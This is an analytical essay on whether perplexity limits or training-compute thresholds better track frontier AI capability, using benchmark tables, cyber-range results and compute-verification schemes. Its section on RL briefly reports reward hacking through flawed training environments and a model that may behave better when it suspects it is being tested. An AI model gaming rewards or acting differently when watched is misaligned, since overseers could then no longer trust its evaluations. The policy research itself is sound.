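Choosing a different limit would not have helped. Any limit strict enough to stop o3 would also have stopped GPT-4.5. A limit between GPT-4o and o3 would have had to fall within a gap of 0.002, well within the measurement noise, and no limit could have separated GPT-4o from o1. The same problem appears at another company, where the abilities of the three Claude models rose by more than 10 points in eight months with no change in loss.

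Pachocki could answer that a limit should respond to what a base model makes possible, not to what its developer has done with it so far. On that view, GPT-4.5 was the right model to stop, because it had the best base and had not yet had a full course of RL. Later models make this fairly plausible. GPT-5.4 has nearly the same loss as GPT-4.5 (0.871 against 0.876) but an ECI of 156 against 138, so a base model at about that level could support far more ability than GPT-4.5 had. But GPT-5.2 reached 153 with a higher loss of 0.888, so weaker bases also had much more potential than anyone could tell in early 2025. Anyone setting a loss limit to cap potential would have to make an assumption about how good post-training will become.

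### The same models under compute thresholds

OpenAI has not published the training compute of any model in the table, so a comparison has to use outside estimates. Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each took a few times 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy said that GPT-4.5 took about ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4, which would be about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic said in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model.

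How much compute RL used in training o1 and o3 is uncertain. If their base models took about as much compute as GPT-4o, RL would have had to use more than pretraining did to bring the total above 10^26 FLOP. That is unlikely for o1 but less clearly so for o3, which OpenAI trained with much more RL.

| Model | ECI | Loss limit of 0.89 | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 129 | Within the limit | Above | Below |
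| GPT-4.5 | 138 | Past the limit | Above | Probably above |
| o1 | 143 | Within the limit | Above | Probably below |
| o3 | 147 | Within the limit | Above | Probably below |

A compute threshold of 10^26 probably has the same flaw as a loss threshold. It would cover GPT-4.5 but miss two more capable models, because both measures mainly reflect the size of the pretraining run. A threshold of 10^25 covers all four models, as well as all three Claude models, so it avoids this flaw but doesn't distinguish GPT-4o from o3. That is acceptable for a law that only determines which companies have duties, but not for a limit that halts development.

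Open models allow a firmer test because their developers publish parameter and training-token counts. The compute figures in the next table come from the usual formula, except that R1's is based on the assumption that compute rose in proportion to its extra chip-hours.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B | September 2023 | 3.8 × 10^24 | 112 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 129 |
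| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | about 3.5 × 10^24 | 140 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 141 |

Kimi K2 scores 29 points more than Falcon 180B although it took less compute to train. The 10^25 threshold covers only Llama 3.1 405B, which is weaker than the three models released after it. Compute does follow ability when the training method stays the same. Meta trained three sizes of Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens each, and their scores rise with compute, from 115 for 8 billion parameters to 125 for 70 billion and 129 for 405 billion.

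The two DeepSeek models differ in post-training. Turning V3 into R1 took about 5 percent more chip-hours and raised the score by almost 7 points. Compute has an advantage over loss here in principle, because it includes RL, but an increase from 3.3 × 10^24 to 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP would not trigger any threshold. The advantage becomes useful only if a developer uses about as much compute for RL as for pretraining.

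### Claude models in 2026

Loss looks like a much better guide than compute to the most recent Claude models. 机器之心 reports both figures for seven of them, including three that Anthropic has used only internally.

| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
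| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Seven models make 21 pairs, and in 20 of them the model with the lower loss has the higher score. The exception is the internal model from August, which has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scores 1.6 points lower. Anthropic's index gives recent Claude models higher scores than Epoch AI's does (Epoch AI puts Fable 5 at 162), perhaps because Anthropic tests Claude in its best internal configuration. This difference matters less here because all the models come from one company.

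The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost everything about Claude improved between June and November. Sorting the seven models by month would predict their abilities at least as well as sorting them by loss. Larger drops in loss also didn't always bring larger gains in score. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, loss fell by 0.002 and the score rose by 4.7 points. From Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2, loss fell by three times as much, but the score rose by only 2.0 points. Someone who knew the loss of Anthropic's next model could guess that it would be more capable than the last one, but not by how much.

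Nobody outside Anthropic can run the same check on compute, because the company has published no totals for these models. The only public information is McCandlish's statement that most of this year's Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Kaplan can see the totals, and according to 机器之心 he considers training compute a far worse guide to a model's ability than loss. His view is somewhat more credible because he gives it in an essay that argues against relying on a loss limit.

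### OpenAI's loss and its test scores

Cotra and Denain put the break in OpenAI's loss trend at February 2026, after which loss fell by 0.156 a year instead of 0.022. The size of the change depends on how the trend lines are fitted, and METR gives a range of about four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If lower loss means more ability, test scores should also have begun to rise much faster. METR finds no such break in the ECI or in its own index, the MCI, which it uses alongside other tests in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

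A rough check with Epoch AI's scores gives the same result.

| Period | Fall in loss per year | Rise in ECI per year |
|---|---|---|
| o1 to GPT-5.2 (December 2024 to December 2025) | 0.016 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol (December 2025 to July 2026) | 0.104 | 13 |

Loss fell more than six times as fast as before, while ability rose about a quarter faster. This would have misled anyone choosing a loss limit at the end of 2025. During that year, ability had risen by almost 11 points as loss fell by 0.016, so they would have expected a further fall of 0.060 to come with a rise of about 40 points, but ability rose by 8.

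METR suggested an explanation on December 5. Techkoll reports that Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich think a model's test scores depend on two things: how well its base model predicts text, and how effectively it uses extra output tokens, for example to reason at length before answering. The ECI and MCI let models use these tokens flexibly, so their scores reflect both. OpenAI's models may have improved mainly in their use of tokens in 2024 and 2025 and mainly in prediction in 2026. In that case, loss would show a sharp break while test scores would rise fairly steadily.

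METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a format that it reviews less thoroughly than its reports. If it is right, models that must answer immediately, or within a small fixed number of tokens, should show the same break in early 2026 as the loss does. OpenAI's finding that models can do more without written reasoning as their loss falls gives the hypothesis some support. Another possibility is that the ECI partly hides the break, since a point on the index need not represent the same amount of ability at 160 as at 140.

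The hypothesis does not explain why the loss suddenly began to fall faster. The LessWrong commenter gw thinks the reason is largely public knowledge (*gw's Shortform*, 2026). OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then apply the accumulated improvements and its unused compute in a few larger runs. Outside estimates put a very large run at three or four months, and gw counts five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, which is enough time for such a run.

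gw offers this as the default explanation that others should have to disprove, not as an established fact. It fits Pachocki's own account, in which long-running research and investment in compute produced most of the acceleration. If it is correct, the recent slope is partly a company catching up, and extending it into 2027 would overstate how fast loss will fall.

Anthropic's curve is consistent with that. Techkoll reports that METR also sees Anthropic's loss falling faster in 2026, but with a less distinct change than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 in March 2023 to Mythos Preview in April 2026, then by about 0.043 a year, roughly twice as fast, until the internal model of November. A company with no backlog of pretraining work would have had a smaller jump.

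Ability accelerated at other times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024, with later additions) separates the ECI trend by company. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both changes came from large-scale RL for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later. Epoch AI also finds that faster growth in ability coincided with RL, reasoning models and more inference compute.

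For OpenAI's models, ability began improving faster in 2024 while loss was almost flat. In 2026, loss began falling faster while ability kept improving at nearly the same pace. A trigger based on loss would have given no warning of the 2024 change and a very strong warning of the 2026 one.

### Hacking a secure network

General ability is only a proxy for danger, and tests of specific dangerous abilities may give a different answer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published one such test on December 1. Its hardest cyber range, a simulated company network called Zero Energy, has stronger security than earlier ranges and no deliberately planted weaknesses. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the results for three OpenAI models, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) gives the number of runs.

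| Model | Loss | Training compute | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.828 | Not published | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.783 | Not published | 11 of 11 completed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | Not published | 12 of 12 |

An infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no defenders were active, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. The results therefore show what the models can do under favorable conditions, not what a member of the public could do with them. Even so, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

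Loss puts the three models in the right order, and a limit of 0.80 would have separated the model that failed from the two that succeeded. The same comparison is impossible for compute without OpenAI's figures. All three models probably exceed the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which GPT-4 had already passed in 2023, so that threshold would not distinguish between them.

This is the most favorable evidence that loss tracks a specific danger, but it covers only three models from one company. GPT-6 Astra also came out later than GPT-5.6 Sol and had different post-training, and either difference could explain its success. To isolate the effect of loss, OpenAI would have to give an older base model the same post-training as GPT-6 Astra and test it on the same range. If that model also succeeded, a limit of 0.80 would have provided little protection.

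The sudden change from no successes to nothing but successes also makes it hard to choose a limit in advance. An attack on a network is a chain of steps, and one failure can end it. If an attack takes 20 steps, a model that completes each step 80 percent of the time will complete the attack in about 1 percent of attempts, while one that completes each step 99 percent of the time will succeed in 82 percent. A fairly smooth improvement in reliability can therefore turn a model that almost always fails into one that usually succeeds. Evaluators using a test like Zero Energy will get little warning of this change unless they also record how far each failed attempt got.

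The test also cannot distinguish the two stronger models. Both reached the top of the scale, so GPT-6.2 Astra's lower loss may have made it a better hacker without raising its score. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts, but a model with a true success rate of 76 percent would do that about 5 percent of the time, so GPT-6 Astra could be noticeably less reliable than its record suggests.

OpenAI's chart labels GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that failed every run, with "expert cybersecurity". Both descriptions can be accurate, because many expert tasks are easier than taking over a well-defended network. But the loss at which a dangerous ability appears depends on the test used to define it. If the danger is "expert cybersecurity", a limit would have had to stop development at a loss above 0.828, whereas a limit based on Zero Energy could have been as low as about 0.79.

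Loss may track the capacity for automated AI research, the danger behind much of the interest in pacing, even less closely. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) find it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing base models into an AI researcher better than any human. That system could then help build smarter ones without any base model crossing the limit. Larsen et al. still support a loss limit because they want development to slow down now, for several reasons, and think a partial measure would help. This is a reasonable argument for a limit, but it does not depend on loss closely tracking the dangerous capability.

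### Biology models, tools and thinking time

Both measures would miss some dangers even if every developer reported accurate figures, including those from models that specialize in biology. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters, so the usual formula puts its training compute at about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a quarter of the European threshold. A bigger model of this kind would still fall outside California's law, which covers only broadly capable models.

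For a model trained only on DNA, loss would be no more informative than compute. Such a model cannot predict OpenAI's computer code, and its loss on DNA has a different scale. Guessing evenly among the four letters gives a perplexity of 4 and a loss of 1.39, and even a good model may not get far below that, since much of a genome is hard to predict. Safety depends more on which DNA the model learned from. The developers of Evo 2 left out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. Adding them back would hardly change the compute or the average loss, but it could make the model much more useful for designing a dangerous virus. Regulators can at least set a separate, lower compute threshold for biology, as President Biden's order did with 10^23 operations. A loss limit for biology would need its own test text and evidence about which values are dangerous.

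Tools change what a finished model can do without changing the model. A model that can only answer questions can explain how to break into a network, but if someone connects it to a command line and a network scanner, it can carry out the attack, observe what fails and try again. Neither the developer's count of training operations nor the loss changes. The same applies when a developer removes safeguards, as AISI did for its test, or when a user links a general model to a specialized biological one.

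Extra thinking time has a similar effect. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of several models, which spend more computation on each answer. In all five cases where Epoch AI has scored both versions, the Pro version scored higher. The difference was 0.3 points for GPT-5, 1.8 for GPT-5.2 and 3.0 for GPT-5.5. Each difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the scores, but if the extra computation had no effect, the Pro version would lead in all five pairs only about 3 percent of the time. Three points is more than two months of progress at the recent pace.

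The effect can be much larger on tasks where a computer can check the result. If a model finds a working attack in 5 percent of its attempts, 50 independent attempts give it a 92 percent chance of finding at least one. Training compute excludes the operations used in those attempts, and loss measures how well the model predicts one token at a time. Caputo warned about this kind of progress in early 2025. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem used about 10,000 agents at once, and a company could run 100,000 copies of the same model without increasing its training compute or changing its loss.

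## What better algorithms do to each threshold

Algorithmic efficiency is the capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. It grows when developers make pretraining more efficient or make a model more capable after pretraining. Both kinds of improvement weaken a fixed compute threshold, but only the second weakens a fixed loss threshold.

### Gains before and after the base model

Better architectures, data and optimizers make pretraining more efficient. A mixture-of-experts architecture like Kimi K2's reduces the arithmetic needed for each token. Well-filtered data contains less text from which the model learns nothing. A better optimizer, the procedure that turns prediction errors into parameter updates, reaches the same loss in fewer steps.

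After pretraining, the developer can add ability through RL, distillation from a stronger model, or letting the model reason for longer before it answers. Epoch AI found that, on three of four measures, reasoning models brought a one-time jump in ability, followed by progress two to three times as fast as before. The fourth measure, which gives models five attempts to submit working code for unusual machine-learning problems without outside tools, showed no acceleration. The other three lean toward programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and RL is easiest to apply. A computer can also check whether an attack on a network succeeded, so RL probably improves hacking faster than it improves dangerous skills that are harder to score.

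Suppose one regulator sets a threshold at 6 × 10^24 FLOP and another sets one at a loss of 1.86, which the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues predicts for that much compute. At first the two rules cover the same models. Then a developer makes its pretraining six times more efficient, so it can reach a loss of 1.86 with 10^24 FLOP. The resulting model is below the compute threshold, but the loss threshold still applies. If the developer then uses RL to make the same base model much better at programming, adding 5 percent to its compute, the improvement doesn't change whether either rule covers the model.

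A threshold keeps marking the same level of ability only if the measured quantity at that level doesn't change. The table shows how each kind of improvement changes the compute and the loss at which a model reaches that level.

| Improvement | Compute at a given ability | Loss at a given ability |
|---|---|---|
| Better architecture, data or optimizer | Falls | Stays about the same |
| RL | Falls | Rises |
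| Distillation during post-training | Falls | Rises |
| Longer reasoning before an answer | Falls | Rises |

A developer under a loss limit could blur this division by moving ordinary next-token prediction into the RL stage, a risk Kaplan has warned about, according to 机器之心. The model would then keep improving at predicting text after the developer had measured its loss, so even some pretraining gains would escape the limit.

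### How fast a compute threshold loses its meaning

If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, then after t years

effective compute of a 10^26 FLOP run = g^t × 10^26

compute needed for today's 10^26 result = 10^26 / g^t

The first line describes a developer that stays just under the threshold and still gets a better model every year. The second describes a smaller developer that needs less and less compute to match today's best model. The next table applies the second line to three values of g.

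| g | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 25 months |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 15 months |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^23 | 12 months |

Estimates of g run from about 2 to 10. Ho and colleagues found in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is a g of 2.8. They measured performance by how well models predicted text, so their figure leaves out gains from post-training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, instead measured ability with benchmark scores and combined them with data on training compute to separate the effect of larger runs from that of better software. Epoch AI summarizes the result as developers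 needing about six times less compute each year for the same capability. The paper describes its efficiency estimates as higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

The figure of 10 is a rumor about what AI companies see internally. At the low end, Patel and Han found gains from data and model design in small models that multiply to about 44-fold over six years, which gives a g of about 1.9.

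Two models with known scores offer a rough check on g. GPT-4, from March 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP and scores 126 on the ECI. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, took a sixth of that compute and scores 133. The compute needed to match GPT-4 therefore fell at least sixfold in 21 months, which implies a g of at least 2.8. Comparing models from two companies mixes progress over time with differences in skill, but the result makes a g below 2 hard to believe for large models.

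The American threshold dates from October 2023, a little over three years ago. If g is 3, a run of 10^26 FLOP today achieves what would have taken about 30 times as much compute then, and if g is 6, about 260 times as much. The threshold now corresponds to much more ability than whatever lawmakers had in mind when they copied it.

### Whether the gains depend on scale

The formulas assume that a new method helps small and large runs equally, which researchers have disputed since 2025. Ho and colleagues' work implied a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested important innovations from that period in small models and could explain less than a tenfold gain, or less than 100-fold after adding other innovations from the literature. They found most of the missing gain only when they compared designs at several sizes, which showed that the Transformer's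 advantage over an older design, the LSTM, grew with compute.

The dispute matters for forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve algorithms ever faster on the same hardware. Forecasters often divide the past growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, and their models predict an explosion if the ratio is high enough. But if past methods gained much of their value from later increases in compute, this ratio is too high to use when compute stays constant.

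Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this objection but thinks the correction is small. He illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so the company reports a gain of about 3.3. To remove the effect of the larger run, it should try the 2026 methods at 10^25 FLOP. If the result matches what the 2025 methods would do with 2.5 × 10^25, the gain at constant compute is 2.5. Davidson argues that companies probably compare methods every few months, and that compute does not grow enough in that time to inflate the result much. He has no company data to confirm this and asks companies to publish theirs.

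For a compute threshold, scale dependence affects the two formulas differently. A developer training at 10^26 FLOP gets the full benefit of a method that works best in large runs, while a developer trying to match today's result with a smaller run gets less. Suppose each year's methods bring a sixfold gain at 10^26 FLOP, and a gain about a fifth smaller for each tenfold reduction in compute. After three years, matching today's 10^26 result would take about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, instead of the 4.6 × 10^23 in the table. Small developers would catch up more slowly, but the best model a large company could train just under the threshold would improve as fast as it would without scale dependence.

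If AI research becomes largely automatic, g will not stay constant and could rise well above 10. At a g of 100, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 10^24 a year later. Developers would also reach a given loss sooner, but that loss would indicate the same things about the base model as it does now.

### A contest with a fixed loss

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, is a small example of how the compute needed to reach a fixed loss can fall. Contestants train a language model on eight H100 chips until its loss reaches 3.28 on FineWeb, a public collection of web text. They started from a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors submitted 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

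A threshold set at a loss of 3.28 would have applied to all 77 models. A threshold set at 45 minutes on this hardware would have missed all the faster runs. To cover the same result by March 2026, it would have had to fall by a factor of about 31, or 6.6 a year, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate for much larger models.

However, the 31-fold gain is in time, and a legal threshold counts operations. Some contestants installed newer software that made the chips work faster, which reduces training time but not the number of operations. If such changes doubled the chips' working speed, the number of operations fell about 16-fold, or by a factor of 4.5 a year, which would still have greatly weakened a compute threshold.

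METR classified the records by how original their ideas were, and credited shallow and moderate changes, such as adjusting settings or adapting a known technique, with about 21-fold of the 31-fold gain. Such work suits AI agents, which had set four of the records by April 2026. The contest also produced at least one idea that works at a far larger scale. Muon, an optimizer introduced in the third record, later helped train Kimi K2, which has about 8,000 times as many parameters as the contest's model.

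The contest is a favorable example for loss thresholds in one respect. It ends when the base model reaches its target, so nobody can win by adding RL, and the example includes none of the gains that a loss threshold misses.

### Strong models below 10^26 FLOP

McCandlish said on December 4 that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. This is the clearest sign that a threshold set at that level no longer catches every frontier model. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes his clarification that the totals include RL, so the figures are not low simply because Anthropic left out post-training.

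McCandlish did not say which models he meant. Vladimir Nesov, who replied to backslashN, thinks the largest models, Mythos and Fable, took more than 10^26 FLOP and that Opus 5.5 probably did too, while several earlier Opus models took less. Nesov had previously guessed 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 series and now considers a figure about a quarter of that. He follows the subject closely, so such a large correction suggests that other outside estimates, including those for OpenAI's models, could also be far off.

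According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish attributes much of the recent gain in AI ability to better algorithms. He expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the algorithm research, even if training runs don't grow much. He also said that relying on the 10^26 FLOP threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation.

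Anthropic has an interest in how people read these figures because they make it look efficient. But they also support the lower threshold of 10^25 that the company has recommended since June. IT之家 reports McCandlish's view that this threshold may affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two thresholds.

According to 机器之心, Kaplan trusts loss more than total compute because algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in ability in recent years. He also thinks that, as AI makes research more productive, a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10^26 FLOP, even if it did not limit the pace of its internal research.

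The forecast is plausible only if Kaplan's developer has better methods than its rivals or if methods improve much faster than anyone has measured so far. Automated research could lead to both. Suppose a rival has equally good methods but triples its training compute every year, so that after two years it uses nine times as much. At a g of 6, the developer that stayed at 10^26 FLOP would need about 15 months of further progress to catch up, so it would no longer be at the frontier. At a g of 100, it would need less than six months.

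At first, better algorithms affect which models are covered by laws with a 10^26 threshold more than which companies are. If Nesov is right about Fable, Anthropic still has the company-wide duties, but California requires no release report for its strong models below the threshold. A company that trained only efficient models could avoid the frontier rules altogether.

A model as capable as Fable 5 could soon be trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Nesov considers a case in which Fable 5, from June 2026, took 3 × 10^26 FLOP. He estimates that pretraining methods that became available later in the year give a threefold gain, so a repeat would take about 10^26 FLOP today. Epoch AI's average rate gives almost the same date. At that rate, an equally capable model would need less than 10^26 FLOP after about seven months, in January 2027, just as New York's law takes effect. It would need less than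 10^25 after 23 months, in the spring of 2028. At a g of 6, lowering the threshold tenfold therefore delays the date when such a model falls below it by only about 15 months.

International agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters face a more serious version of this problem. backslashN points to Plan A, a proposal to publish algorithmic advances that assumes inspectors could watch every cluster big enough to use them dangerously. If the cluster size needed shrinks sixfold a year, inspectors have to find ever smaller clusters. Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, concludes that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumes and that a pause could not last as long. Nesov replies that the danger depends on how much compute the worrying abilities require. By his figures, a model as capable as Fable 5 would still take 10^26 FLOP, which is hard to hide today.

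### How much progress a loss limit would leave

A loss threshold holds against better pretraining, but developers can keep improving what they build on a base model. Ivanov measured how much that matters with his 19 open reasoning models, which came out between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted an equation of the form

ECI = a + b × loss + c × release date

with each base model's loss corrected for differences in tokens. The coefficient c is the gain over time that a lower loss does not explain. It came out at 6.9 ECI points a year, with a 95 percent interval of 4.8 to 9.0. If two models have base models with the same loss and one came out a year later, the later one scores 6.9 points higher on average. Loss and release date together account for 90 percent of the variation in scores (an R² of 0.90).

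Over the reasoning-model era, the best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, and models at a fixed loss improved 52 percent as fast, with an interval of 35 to 75 percent. If developers could no longer lower their loss but everything else continued as before, they would progress about half as fast as usual. Ivanov concludes that a loss limit could at most halve the speed of progress, which he says would be better than doing nothing and might even be the right amount.

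His result also shows how long a margin of safety would last. Suppose regulators set a loss limit where the best models are 10 ECI points short of a dangerous level. Without the limit, developers would gain 13.3 points a year and cover that distance in nine months. Under the limit, they would gain 6.9 points a year and take 17 months, so regulators would need to replace the limit even if every developer obeyed it.

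The percentage depends on the comparison. Ivanov cites an Epoch AI trend of 16.6 points a year for the overall frontier, and 6.9 is 42 percent of that. Epoch AI also gives 14 points a year, which would make it 49 percent. Fitting the equation to models from a single company changed the estimate more, but 52 percent stayed within the error range each time.

Many open developers publish parameter and token counts, so a similar calculation is possible for compute and would allow a direct comparison of the two thresholds. Single pairs of models are too unreliable for this. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 took almost the same compute, and the eight-point gap between their scores implies progress of about 14 points a year. But DeepSeek-R1, which took only slightly more compute, had scored within a point of Kimi K2 six months earlier.

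### Closed models and a world with a limit

Developers of closed models have at times improved much faster at a fixed loss than Ivanov's open models did. Anthropic's index rose about 16 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and OpenAI's rose about 24 points a year from GPT-4o to o3, both with almost no change in loss. A loss limit would hardly have slowed either company during those months.

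Both sequences include the arrival of large-scale RL for reasoning, which Epoch AI describes as a one-time jump. Ivanov's sample contains only reasoning models, so it covers just the steadier improvement after the jump. His 6.9 points a year may be a fair estimate for closed companies between such jumps, but it doesn't account for the next technique of that importance, which could bring years' worth of expected gains in a few months.

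Progress may also be slower at a fixed loss. Open developers can train on the outputs of stronger closed models, so part of what looks like better post-training may come from better base models at other companies. If a limit held those models back too, open developers would have less to copy. RL also tends to work better on a strong base model, because the model has to succeed at a task sometimes before it can learn from its successes. If the base model can't improve, each further round of RL might add less.

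On the other hand, developers would respond to a limit by moving researchers and compute from pretraining to RL and longer reasoning. Ivanov is unsure whether his estimate would apply once these became the only ways to improve. His data come from companies that were free to choose the most productive kind of research, and a limit would take that choice away. The effects point in opposite directions and nobody has measured either, so "at most halve" is better read as a rough guess than as a bound.

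Kaplan objects that this shift would also make models less safe. He expects companies under a limit to combine smaller, cheaper base models with very intensive RL. According to 机器之心, Anthropic uses thousands of RL environments, the simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards, and a flaw in even one can teach a model to pursue a high score by improper means. Kaplan offers some early evidence that stronger base models respond better to alignment training. Automated audits of four Claude models that went through post-training at about the same time scored them for misaligned behavior, with lower scores being better. The scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest model, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

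The comparison covers only four models, and Kaplan notes that Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it might be in a test, so it may have behaved well partly because it suspected it was being observed. The comparison also varies the base model, while a limit would mainly vary the amount of RL. The results support his claim that weaker base models are harder to align but don't directly test his claim that more RL would make them worse.

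Lorica reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that Anthropic, like Stein-Perlman, warns that companies could keep improving their training methods during a temporary limit. Suppose a limit lasts a year and pretraining research continues in small experiments that make training three times more efficient. The first large run after the limit would then get three times as much out of the same compute, and a company that had bought more chips in the meantime would gain even more. Developers would recover much of the lost progress in one step, and safety researchers would face a larger jump between two models than without the limit.

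## Checking a developer's figure from outside

Almost every figure for a leading closed model comes from its developer or from an outsider's guess. Chips, buildings and electricity bills are physical evidence of compute, but most of this evidence shows a company's total rather than the amount it used for one model. Loss can't be observed from outside the company, but anyone with access to the base model can measure it again within hours.

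### What outsiders can see of compute

A handful of companies design nearly all the chips that can train a large model, and their accounts and export licenses show roughly how many each buyer gets. The number of chips limits what the buyer can train. With 100,000 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed, a company can perform about 1.2 × 10^27 operations a year. It could spend those operations on one very large model, on twelve models at the American threshold, or on no training at all if it only runs existing models for customers.

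Those 100,000 chips, with their servers and cooling, draw roughly 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes. A site of that size needs a substation and rows of cooling units, which are visible in satellite photographs. Epoch AI uses such photographs and building permits to estimate the capacity of the largest sites. The power draw also gives some indication of what the chips are doing. Meta reported in 2024 that when tens of thousands of chips pause and resume together during training, a site's consumption can jump by tens of megawatts. Answering customers' questions produces a smoother load, though a company can smooth out the jumps from training too.

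None of this shows which model the chips are working on. Software assigns chips to jobs and can reassign them within minutes. A hall with 25,000 H100s may spend four months on one run of 10^26 FLOP or on ten separate runs of 10^25, and it looks the same from outside. A single run of 10^25 needs only about 2,500 of those chips for four months and about 3.5 megawatts, which fits in part of an ordinary data center. Watching sites from outside is therefore of some use for the American threshold and almost no use for the European one.

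A developer that rents its chips leaves records with the cloud provider. The bill lists the type of chip and the hours, so the provider can calculate the most compute the customer could have used without looking at the customer's data. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American providers report foreign customers who train large models that could be used for cyberattacks. But providers bill by account, not by model, and large developers use several providers. Anthropic, for example, has used Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so none of the three has a record of all its compute.

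Only the developer's training logs connect operations to a particular model. They record how many chips worked on each step, how many tokens the model processed and how the loss changed. A dishonest developer can edit a log, but the total still has to match the cloud bill and the operation count calculated from parameters and tokens. If a developer reports 9 × 10^25 FLOP and its bill shows 100 million H100-hours for the project, the reported figure implies that the chips ran at only 25 percent of peak speed. At 40 percent, they would have performed 1.4 × 10^26 operations, which is above the American threshold. The developer would have to explain the low speed or say what else the chips did.

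Without such records, outsiders estimate training compute from a model's speed and price, the size of the developer's clusters, and remarks by employees. Epoch AI treats its more confident estimates as accurate within a factor of three, its less confident ones within a factor of ten, and its speculative ones within a factor of 30. Even a more confident estimate may not settle which side of a threshold a model is on. For example, an estimate of 5 × 10^25 FLOP with a threefold error ranges from 1.7 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26, so the model could be above or below a threshold of 10^26.

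### Proof from saved checkpoints

In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed a way to connect chips to training runs. Firmware on each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model parameters held in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a transcript of every large run, containing the data, settings and checkpoints. Inspectors would then pick chips at random, read the fingerprints and ask the developer to show which declared run each one belongs to. They would also track chips from the factory onward, so that no company could train on chips nobody knew about.

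Random sampling keeps the number of inspections small. If 5 percent of a company's chips worked on an undeclared run, checking 60 chips gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that did, whether the company has ten thousand chips or a million.

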